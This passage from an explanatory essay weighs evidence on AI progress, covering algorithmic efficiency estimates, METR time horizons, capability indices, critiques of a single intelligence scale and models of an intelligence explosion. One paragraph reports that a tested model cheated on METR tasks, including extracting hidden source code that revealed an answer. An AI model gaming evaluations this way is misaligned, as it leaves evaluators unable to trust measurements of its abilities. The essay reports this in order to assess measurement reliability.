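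He gave several reasons. Doubling the size of a problem usually more than doubles the time needed to solve it, and faster computers also hold more data. For example, if the time grows as the square of the number of files, a machine that is 100 times faster but holds 100 times as many files takes 100 times longer. Some parts of a computer also improve faster than others, as when hard disk capacity grew faster than the speed of the connections to the disks. The worst problem is that software is brittle. A small mistake can stop a whole program, and large programs fill up with old code that every new part has to work around.

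Lanier also doubted that a neural network growing with Moore's law could eventually rewrite its own software. He thought that things that change quickly cannot change very much. Germs, for example, soon evolve resistance to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements".

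His complaint was fair for office software, but software for some fixed problems has improved greatly. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions. Solvers from 2019 running on computers from 1999 did about as well as solvers from the early 2000s running on computers from 2019, so two decades of better algorithms improved performance about as much as two decades of better chips. A survey of over 100 families of algorithms had more mixed results. On problems of moderate size, 30 to 43 per cent of the families had improved faster than hardware, but many had barely improved.

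Kurzweil's favourite example was a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. But this is a single problem, and Ho and colleagues cite a much smaller gain from algorithms for linear programming in general, the branch of mathematics it comes from. That gain was ninefold between about 2001 and 2020, compared with twentyfold from hardware.

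Lanier himself mentioned two exceptions, speech recognition and translation. In both fields, developers later replaced most hand-written rules with systems that learn statistical patterns from examples. Lanier had complained that software "demands perfection in a universe that prefers statistics". Learned systems are much less brittle in this sense, because a small change to one parameter rarely breaks them.

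### The complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *Technology Review* that the singularity was not near. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* outlines their argument. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these would succeed by 2045.

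Their best-known point about the first way is that as scientists learn more about a natural system, they usually need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake. It would slow down brain science just when Kurzweil's timetable requires it to speed up. They were no more hopeful about starting from scratch, because AI programs had stayed narrow. The best medical programs contained detailed knowledge of the human body but could not infer that a tightrope walker would have good balance.

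Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil Responds* that Allen had ignored the arguments in his book. One is that the brain's design must be fairly simple because the genome contains it. Kurzweil estimates that the genome is only 30 to 100 million bytes after compression, which would make the design about a billion times simpler than the finished brain. He attributes the rest of the brain's complexity to repeated patterns and learning.

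This argument limits how long the answer can be, but is little help in judging how hard it is to find. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet programmers needed decades to write a program that played it well. Language models are better evidence for Kurzweil's view. A few hundred lines of code can define and train a simple one, and training then sets millions or billions of parameters that nobody wrote.

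The complexity brake may well be real, since neuroscientists are still far from a full account of the brain. But AI developers built capable systems without such an account by training networks on data, and they still understand only a little of what happens inside those networks.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, explained this kind of success in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that use growing compute had repeatedly beaten methods that relied on human knowledge of the subject. In chess, massive search beat programs built around an understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical learning beat rules about words and the vocal tract. Sutton argued that building in knowledge helps at first but eventually holds a system back. He recommended search and learning, because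 both keep improving as compute grows.

If he is right, Lanier and Allen were wrong to look for progress in better rules or an understanding of the mind, because software can improve without either.

Sutton's history is somewhat oversimplified. Deep Blue, his chess example, also contained a great deal of chess knowledge that its programmers had put in by hand. People also had to invent the general methods. One of the most important is the transformer, the 2017 neural network design that most language models use, which is arguably one of Lanier's "unforeseen intellectual achievements".

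The lesson also complicates the hardware argument, because if a method wins by making good use of growing compute, its advantage may level off when compute stops growing.

### How to measure better software

Researchers measure *algorithmic efficiency* by choosing a level of performance and tracking how much compute developers need to reach it. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet set a record at recognising objects in photographs. By 2019 developers could match its accuracy with 44 times less training compute, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. *Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. A developer with 10 times the compute and software that is 3 times as efficient has 30 times the effective compute.

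Ho and colleagues estimated the rate for language models from 231 models released between 2012 and 2023. They started from a scaling law like the one that Hoffmann's team fitted to Chinchilla, and assumed that better software acts like a steadily growing supply of parameters and text:

L = A / (N·e^(at))^α + B / (D·e^(bt))^β.

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of tokens, and t the time in years since a base year. The other constants are fitted to the data. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so software raises effective compute at a continuous rate of a + b per year. The best fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss halves about every eight months, a roughly threefold gain in efficiency each year.

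Later estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) compares several of them, including one that Epoch AI published in December 2025. The highest comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a research organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded.)

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
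|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | loss on text, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64, with updated data |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | capability, mostly from pretraining | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, December 2025 | least compute for a given benchmark score, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200, around a best guess of 20 |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different kinds of improvement. The 2024 study covers only pretraining, while the later ones include some gains from what developers do afterwards, such as training models to reason. Reasoning models also use more compute on each answer, which isn't counted as training compute.

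MIRI's figure measures *catch-up* progress, or how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls once some developer has reached it. Developers who are catching up know that the goal is achievable, and they can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance for 3 per cent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. Progress towards superintelligence depends on progress at the frontier, where developers have no stronger model to copy.

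Catch-up is also hard to measure precisely. MIRI drew a separate trend line for each of twelve benchmark scores and found gains ranging from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The twofold figure came from two models released five weeks apart. The median gain was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. In the discussion below the full post, a critic argued that this spread suggested the method was unreliable, but agreed that catch-up was probably faster than threefold a year. Developers may also have tuned newer models to do well on benchmarks, which would make the gains look larger than they are.

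The lower estimates have problems too. Ho's team assumed that all developers have equally good software at any given time, but the developers with the best methods often have the most compute, and a statistical fit can easily attribute the effects of one to the other. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* avoids part of this problem by comparing only successive versions of Qwen, a family of Chinese models. It estimates progress of about fourfold a year, based on a handful of comparisons.

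Several well-known estimates fall between threefold and fourfold a year, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that some concern the cost of training a model and others the cost of running one, so they are not directly comparable. Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, now guesses that software improves about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. The evidence supports an estimate of about severalfold a year, and nothing more precise.

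### If hardware stood still

Even the lower rates of software progress would matter a great deal. If training compute stopped growing for two years while software kept improving at its usual rate, effective compute would rise 9-fold if that rate is threefold a year, or 36-fold if it is sixfold. Physical compute, growing at its recent rate of 4.5 times a year, increases about 20-fold in two years.

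Forecasts of AI are therefore very sensitive to the rate of software progress. In the earlier example based on Cotra's method, better software halved the compute required every two and a half years, and developers could afford the system after about twenty years. If software instead cut the compute required to a third each year, they could afford it after about eleven. Epoch AI notes that underestimating software progress may have made Cotra's original forecast more than a decade too late.

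These calculations assume that software would keep improving at the same pace if hardware stopped improving. Evidence from the past decade can't show this directly, because compute and software improved together throughout.

### Gains that grow with compute

Ho's team estimated that better software was worth 22,000 times more compute between 2014 and 2023, but warned that nobody had directly observed a gain of that size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where the estimated gain came from.

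They first trained small language models with and without the main improvements of the period. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than half. Together, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, they made training only 7.9 times more efficient. Adding generous published estimates for untested improvements brought the total to about 76 times, which left a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

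They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, but 29 times less to reach a lower one. When Gundlach's team extended these trends to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, the total gain came to 3,360 times. The transformer and Chinchilla's rule for balancing model size and training text, which both help developers more when they have more compute, accounted for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

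Measured software progress can therefore continue even when nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers keep the same transformer design and train it with about four times more compute each year, its efficiency appears to grow by 63 per cent a year compared with an LSTM. It doesn't grow at all compared with an older transformer that scales equally well.

However, the experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP for the LSTMs, while the conclusions concern models trained with about 100,000 times more. Epoch AI calls this a heroic extrapolation. Gundlach's team also acknowledge that the LSTM might have scaled better if researchers had tuned it for as many years as the transformer. The transformer's growing advantage seems real, but its size at the frontier is uncertain.

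Compute also limits developers' search for improvements. A University of Chicago team, writing in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reviewed past advances and found that the largest ones had needed a lot of compute to develop and test. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas work at small scale but fail at large scale. If so, a developer whose supply of chips stopped growing could still look for better methods but would struggle to test the ones that matter only in larger models, even if AI systems did the research.

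### Better data

Much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that the term is misleading, because it covers everything that remains after subtracting the effect of compute. Developers used to train models on raw web pages, but they now filter their text carefully, add synthetic examples of the tasks they want a model to do, and pay data suppliers billions of dollars.

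Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by combining seven public training recipes, one for each year from 2019 to 2025, with seven public text collections from the same years. At 10^19 FLOP per model, switching from the oldest text to the newest helped as much as using 12 times more compute, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest helped only as much as using 3.7 times more. Together, the changes in text and recipes improved efficiency by about 1.57 times a year, roughly half the rate Ho's team found.

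This is good evidence that data matters, but it probably overstates the importance of data at the frontier. Small models benefit most from careful filtering because they have little capacity to spare for low-quality data, while a large model can absorb more of everything. Many improvements to model design are also meant mainly to keep very large training runs from failing, so most of their benefit doesn't show up in an experiment with small models.

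Progress from better data still depends partly on hardware. Filtering a text once helps every later model, but most of the collections that Patel and Han used are selections from the same crawl of the web, and selecting from a fixed stock can only help so much. To go further, developers need new data from people or synthetic data, which takes compute to produce. Distillation also depends on hardware, because somebody must first train a stronger model. Developers with few chips can benefit from distillation, but only while others keep paying for larger models. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

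### Why the two trends cannot be extrapolated separately

Forecasters often multiply separate growth rates for hardware and software, which can mislead because software gains can depend on growth in compute. For example, if the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by 63 per cent a year when compute grows 4.1-fold, it is growing slightly faster than the cube root of compute. If compute then grew only 1.4-fold a year, as it might with constant budgets, the advantage would grow by about 12 per cent a year. A forecaster who kept using 63 per cent would overestimate effective compute about fortyfold after ten years.

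Not all software progress depends on hardware in this way. Epoch AI found that AI capabilities improved over the year before its analysis without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Software would probably keep improving if hardware were frozen, but its gains over two years would probably be smaller than the 9-fold or 36-fold gains in the earlier example. If growth in compute slows around 2029, software progress will probably slow too, though nobody has measured by how much.

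## What capability trends measure and whether they lead to superintelligence

Forecasters can measure capability directly instead of guessing how much more compute or better software will increase it. Models now do work they could not do a year ago, whatever the cause, and several measures of capability have risen steadily for years. These trends are a better starting point than transistor counts for arguing that superintelligence is coming. The argument still depends on premise 3, that this capability is general and will pass the human level in virtually all domains if it continues to grow.

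### How METR builds a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure that has become the best-known evidence for rapid progress, METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it:

1. METR collects tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a computer can score automatically. The version of January 2026 has 228.
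2. Skilled professionals with about five years' experience attempt most of them. METR takes an average of the successful attempts as the task's length, and estimates the length where it has no reliable times.
3. The AI model gets a set of software tools and attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a human t hours.

The curve has the form

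p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50 per cent time horizon and β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

Time horizons are much shorter at success rates above 50 per cent. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50 per cent success rate, but only about 4 hours at 80 per cent. Those two figures fit a curve with β = 1, which would put the 99 per cent horizon at about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them accurately, but it expects them to follow a similar trend.

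A time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A time horizon also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance of succeeding at every task of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

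### From minutes to a working week

METR's results since GPT-4 show very fast growth.

| Model | Released or tested | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
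| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | |

(The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from January 2026. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent.)

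When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it calculated that time horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The trend therefore seems to have sped up, but the figures depend a good deal on the tasks. Changing the set alone raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes, and on the old set the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The measurements are also least certain for the longest tasks. METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

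Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update METR published in November, uses much longer tasks. Press reports, including Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), give its main results as a horizon of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. So the exponential trend has continued beyond what the old tests could measure.

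Cheating by models makes the measurement even harder. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the answer. METR usually counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding these attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

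### The Capabilities Index and FrontierMath

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. Its statistical model assumes that each AI system m has a capability C and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a steepness α, and that the system's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

Fitting this to all the results at once lets Epoch AI compare models that never took the same tests. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, as they are for IQ. GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167. Since 2024, the best score has risen about 14 or 15 points a year.

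This agrees well with METR's results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, describes a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. Fifteen points a year are therefore three doublings, or one every four months. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both measures rely heavily on tasks with clear right answers, which developers also train their models to solve, so a distortion in one is likely to affect the other.

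Scores have risen most dramatically on Epoch AI's FrontierMath problems. The hardest, called Tier 4, are research-level. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had solved 42 of the 43 problems in a new version, and it then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best models. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems in between, but corrections couldn't plausibly explain a rise from 5 per cent to nearly 100.

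### What a longer horizon would establish

If a horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months, it reaches T hours after 4 × log₂(T/16) months. It would therefore reach a working month (167 hours) after about 14 months and a working year (2,000 hours) after about 28. Six months into this forecast, in September 2026, the horizon should have been 45 hours. METR's result for GPT-6 Astra was about a working week (40 hours).

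Changing the assumptions changes the dates by a year or more. With the seven-month doubling time that Kwa's team found in 2025, models would reach tasks that take a person a working month in 24 months, and tasks that take a working year in 49. The highest and lowest values for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of 24, or a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. Reaching 80 per cent reliability would take about eight months longer than reaching 50 per cent, and reaching 99 per cent would take more than two years longer.

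If the forecast is right and a model reaches a horizon of 2,000 hours in 2028, it would complete, about half the time, well-specified software projects that take a skilled newcomer a year. That would be enormously valuable, but a long horizon does not by itself show that a model can do anything people can't, because people can do every task on METR's scale.

A time horizon can even become infinite without a model becoming any more general. Suppose for simplicity that a model has the same chance λ of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work. It completes a task of t hours with probability e^(−λt), so its 50 per cent horizon is 0.69/λ. A fatal mistake every 23 hours on average gives a horizon of 16 hours, one every 2,900 hours gives a working year, and no fatal mistakes gives an infinite horizon. Compilers, which translate code into a form that a processor can run, have been close to an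 infinite horizon for decades. They reliably do work that would take a person years by hand, but nobody thinks they are superintelligent.

Kwa and colleagues attribute the rise in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Adapting to mistakes is a much broader skill than translating code. METR excludes work that people could easily split into independent pieces, such as a thousand separate one-hour problems, and its longest tasks resemble debugging a complex system in which every repair reveals a new problem. A model that succeeds at such tasks has to plan and notice when the plan has failed. Those abilities are useful in many fields, though the trend cannot show how far they carry over.

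Some people in the field take the extrapolation much further. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". "Naively" is an important qualification, and Cotra also says the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. A time horizon, however long, is evidence of extreme superintelligence only if the ability it measures extends to other kinds of work.

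### Work that a computer cannot mark

The trend may not extend that far, because developers have trained their models hardest on the kind of work that benchmarks contain. Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer, and tasks with checkable answers are also easy to include in a benchmark.

The blog post *How to game the METR plot* objects that many of the most important tasks in the original set were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises, which OpenAI had openly said it was training its programming models to do. The post doesn't accuse anyone of cheating, but it says a developer could move up the chart by buying more training examples of this kind. It adds that with only 14 tasks in the relevant range, one or two more successes would noticeably lengthen the horizon.

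METR's new tests include some work that needs judgement, and the models did badly at it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results. In earlier work, METR had found that agents' performance dropped substantially when people judged their work as a whole instead of running an automatic test; a program can pass every test and still be too badly organised to use.

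METR examined Anthropic's own capability index this autumn and raised a similar doubt. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and might overstate the real improvement.

Naam thinks that evidence from real work is enough to reject the extrapolations. He cites figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At Google, models succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes. At OpenAI the figure was about 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted it upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating from the Capabilities Index to METR's scale gives horizons 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's.

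Part of this gap arises because METR's human participants are new to each task. Someone who already knows the project might finish up to ten times faster, which would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. Even the full factor of 33 is only about five doublings. If the horizon on real work also doubled every four months, it would stay 20 months behind the benchmark and eventually reach the same levels.

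Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. OpenAI's horizon on real work rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. If that continues, extending METR's line will give increasingly wrong dates for real work. However, a few months at one company are weak evidence, and the tasks probably changed. Staff who find that a model can handle routine requests are likely to give it harder ones of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement.

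### Learning on the job

People become good at a job partly by doing it for a long time, and language models mostly don't. A developer trains a model, then releases it with fixed parameters. During a task, the model can use any text in its context window, including notes it has made, but its parameters don't change. An employee who has spent a year at a company knows which customers exaggerate and which parts of the code are risky to change. A model has to get such knowledge from its notes every time.

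Researchers call the missing ability *continual learning*. METR's scale measures little of it, because METR chooses tasks that need no previous knowledge of a project to make the comparison with humans fair. A model could therefore go from a week to a year on this scale and still learn less on the job than a good trainee.

*From AGI to ASI* (artificial superintelligence), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), describes a relatively broad consensus that today's methods are not enough for human-level AGI. It lists continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning among the weaknesses. It also notes that many researchers are working on these problems, and that developers may be able to add what is missing without replacing the present approach. If that succeeded, every copy of a digital system could receive what one copy learned, an advantage over people,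 who have to teach each colleague separately.

It is hard to say how serious the gap is. The gap may hardly slow progress if good notes and regular retraining can do most of what human memory does. Otherwise, a model that solves research problems in mathematics may remain a poor replacement for an experienced office manager.

### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, objected to this style of argument. He called it the first-step fallacy, taking the idea from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that AI has been moving along a continuum towards human intelligence since the first programs, so that every improvement, however small, counts as progress. Dreyfus liked his brother Stuart's comparison with a monkey that climbs a tree and claims to be making progress towards the moon. Records of the monkey's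 height would show steady improvement until it reached the top of the tree.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell repeated the objection in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). The first of the four fallacies she describes is that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. She recalls that people greeted the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing program Watson and the language model GPT-3 as first steps towards something much more general. Dreyfus thought common sense was the unexpected obstacle in each generation, and Mitchell largely agrees.

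The objection identifies a gap in the argument. Sixteen hours is closer to 2,000 hours than 3.5 minutes was, but it is closer to superintelligence only if the same methods can reach it. The trend is no evidence of whether they can, because METR's line would look the same either way until progress stopped.

Mitchell's examples did not all turn out alike, however. Deep Blue's chess programming led to almost nothing outside games. GPT-3's method, by contrast, produced a series of models that can write programs, prove theorems and hold a conversation, and developers did not have to start again for each new skill. Genewein and colleagues mention some recent results of this breadth:

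- a proof about the equations of fluid flow, followed by hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many of them in a form that a computer can check
- a translation of 500,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in under two weeks
- nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, with draft repairs
- proposals for using existing drugs against other diseases

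Experts have yet to confirm some of these results, and most are in fields where answers are relatively easy to check. Still, a single method has taken AI much further across mathematics and programming than Dreyfus would have expected. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon measure to benchmarks in other fields, including self-driving cars and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential trends, but at very different levels, and expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to differ by several powers of ten.

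This breadth makes the monkey a poor comparison for language models, but Dreyfus's worry partly remains, because their progress may still stop at judgement. METR's poor results for AI-designed evaluations do little to show whether judgement is a lasting obstacle or a skill that developers had not yet found a way to train.

The best models don't improve in everything at once. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz says in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest frontier model, is intelligent, but that he found it less useful than its predecessor in many ways. This is one person's impression, but a single capability score would not show such a change.

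### Whether intelligence lies on one scale

Some critics think the concept of superintelligence makes no sense. Kevin Kelly, who had earlier criticised Kurzweil's charts, argues in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which no person can do, but nobody would call squirrels more intelligent than people. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney also deny that intelligence can be placed on a single scale on which machines could surpass us. If these critics are right, a line on a chart from animals through humans to superintelligence doesn't describe anything.

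Suppose an AI system scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in diplomacy, and a person scores 40 and 60. If both subjects count equally, the AI system has the higher average, 60 to 50. If diplomacy counts three times as much as mathematics, the person has the higher average, 55 to 45. Neither weighting is the correct one, so the question of which is more intelligent has no definite answer in this case.

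Genewein and colleagues rely on a formal measure that does put every possible agent on one scale. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are both among the report's authors, proposed it in 2007. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate, together with a goal. V is the reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for most. Nobody can actually calculate the score, because K is uncomputable, but it is well defined once someone has chosen a programming language for the descriptions.

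This proves that a single scale is possible, but it is a weak reply to Kelly because anyone can turn many dimensions into one number by choosing weights. A different programming language changes the weights, which could reverse the ranking of two agents with different strengths. An average over all computable worlds may also have little to do with success in the actual world. The report itself uses the score only as a rough guide.

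A better reply is that a system scoring 90 in mathematics and 70 in diplomacy would beat the person whatever the weights were. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence similarly requires much better performance than humans in virtually all domains of interest, which means comparing performance within each domain, without an overall scale. Squirrels are not a counterexample, because they are better than people at very few things.

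Kelly also argues that engineers always face trade-offs and can't make one thing that is best at everything. That is probably true, and a superintelligence might well lose at chess to a specialised program that used the same amount of compute. But to count as a superintelligence it only has to outperform people, whose brains face trade-offs too and have to run on 20 watts and fit through a birth canal.

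Rejecting the single scale therefore leaves superintelligence possible, but it makes the trends considerably weaker evidence of progress toward it. A rising score on the Capabilities Index could come from large gains in a few domains and none in others. Assessing whether a system is approaching superintelligence requires looking at the domains separately, especially those where it is weakest.

### Superhuman in some domains

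By that standard, superhuman performance in a few domains isn't partial superintelligence. DeepMind's AlphaGo plays Go better than any person, and its AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any person can, but Genewein and colleagues say that neither counts as ASI. Language models can read several books in seconds and have memorised large parts of the internet, but they still design evaluations that METR's staff can't use.

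The report expects such uneven profiles to last. It defines AGI as a system at about the level of the median human in most cognitive tasks. Since current models are already superhuman in many respects, the first AGI will be too. Superhuman results in some domains therefore come before general human-level ability. A superhuman proof shows superhuman ability in only one domain, which is not enough to conclude that superintelligence has arrived.

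Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar for ASI than Bostrom does for superintelligence. They require it to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and to do so at least ten times faster. It must do this on virtually all tasks.

Ten thousand people working for ten years put in about 200 million hours. If a time horizon on METR's scale started at 16 hours and doubled every four months, it would reach that length in just under eight years. This result means very little, because it assumes nearly 24 more doublings, most of them far beyond any task on which METR could time a human. It also treats the joint work of 10,000 people as one person's very long task, and it covers only software.

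### Whether quantity becomes quality

Even if individual AI systems stopped improving at about the human level, running many copies of them might still lead to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of copies of a human-level AGI, each working far faster than a person. They find it hard to argue against this being the step from AGI to ASI. On this view, the difficult question is whether compute can grow for long enough to run so many copies.

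By one estimate, effective compute grows about tenfold a year, because hardware improves 1.5-fold, investment grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. At that rate, effective compute that can run one copy of an AI system today would grow enough to run a million in six years. If investment stopped growing, the cost of a fixed amount of AI work would still fall about fourfold a year on these figures, and a millionfold increase would take ten years. The ten-year figure assumes that software would keep improving at its usual rate while hardware budgets stayed flat, which is doubtful.

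The argument resembles Aaronson's thousands of sped-up Einsteins, but it starts from a much less talented individual. Many ordinary performers don't always add up to an excellent one. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game of chess over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move and had strong young players to advise them.

Human organisations do better than that crowd because their members specialise and divide the work. The report acknowledges that nobody knows how far copies of one model would benefit from this, since identical copies may all make the same mistakes. But copies can share what they have learned almost instantly, and an AI manager could talk to every employee at once. The argument is convincing for problems that people can solve by trying many approaches and checking the results, such as finding a proof or a faulty line of code. It is less convincing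 for problems where somebody first has to recognise a good idea, because even a million mediocre judges may prefer the wrong one.

Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's authors, suggests a deeper limit, which the report calls the abstraction barrier. Language models learn from text in which people have already turned the world into concepts, and they may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. The report gives the example of a hypothetical present-day model trained on just as much text, but with only the scientific knowledge people had before Isaac Newton. According to the report, it seems very unlikely that such a model would reason its way to general relativity without the concepts of calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

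That seems plausible, but it holds models to a standard that no individual human meets. Einstein relied on calculus and electromagnetism, which earlier scientists had spent centuries developing, partly by doing experiments. A fair comparison would give the AI systems instruments, each other's results and a long time to work, and nobody has tried this. The recent results in mathematics don't settle the matter either, because they mostly answer questions that people posed, in terms that people invented. A better test would be whether an AI system can introduce a concept that scientists then find they need.

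## AI research done by AI and the prospect of runaway growth

Premise 4 of the hardware argument is that growth continues rapidly and far beyond the human level. The growth of compute gives this premise little support, since that growth may slow around 2029. Most people who believe it rely instead on Good's feedback argument that better machines would design even better machines.

Technologies often help people improve those same technologies, but this feedback usually has very little effect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of the 1959 Xerox 914 photocopier. It saved trips to the library for researchers, including the Xerox engineers designing the next photocopier, but it did not lead to runaway progress in photocopiers. Whether AI is different depends on how strong its feedback is.

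### The growth equation

Recent models of an intelligence explosion mostly start from one equation, as Ord explains:

dA/dt = kA^r.

Here A is a measure of AI capability, dA/dt is its growth rate, and k is a constant. The exponent r describes how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. If r is 1, a system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, and A grows exponentially. If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If r is above 1, A grows hyperbolically and rises to infinity at a definite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

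The equation implies that each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take two years.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 150 years | never |
| 0.9 | 7% longer | 28 years | never |
| 1 | the same | 20 years | never |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 15 years | 30 years |
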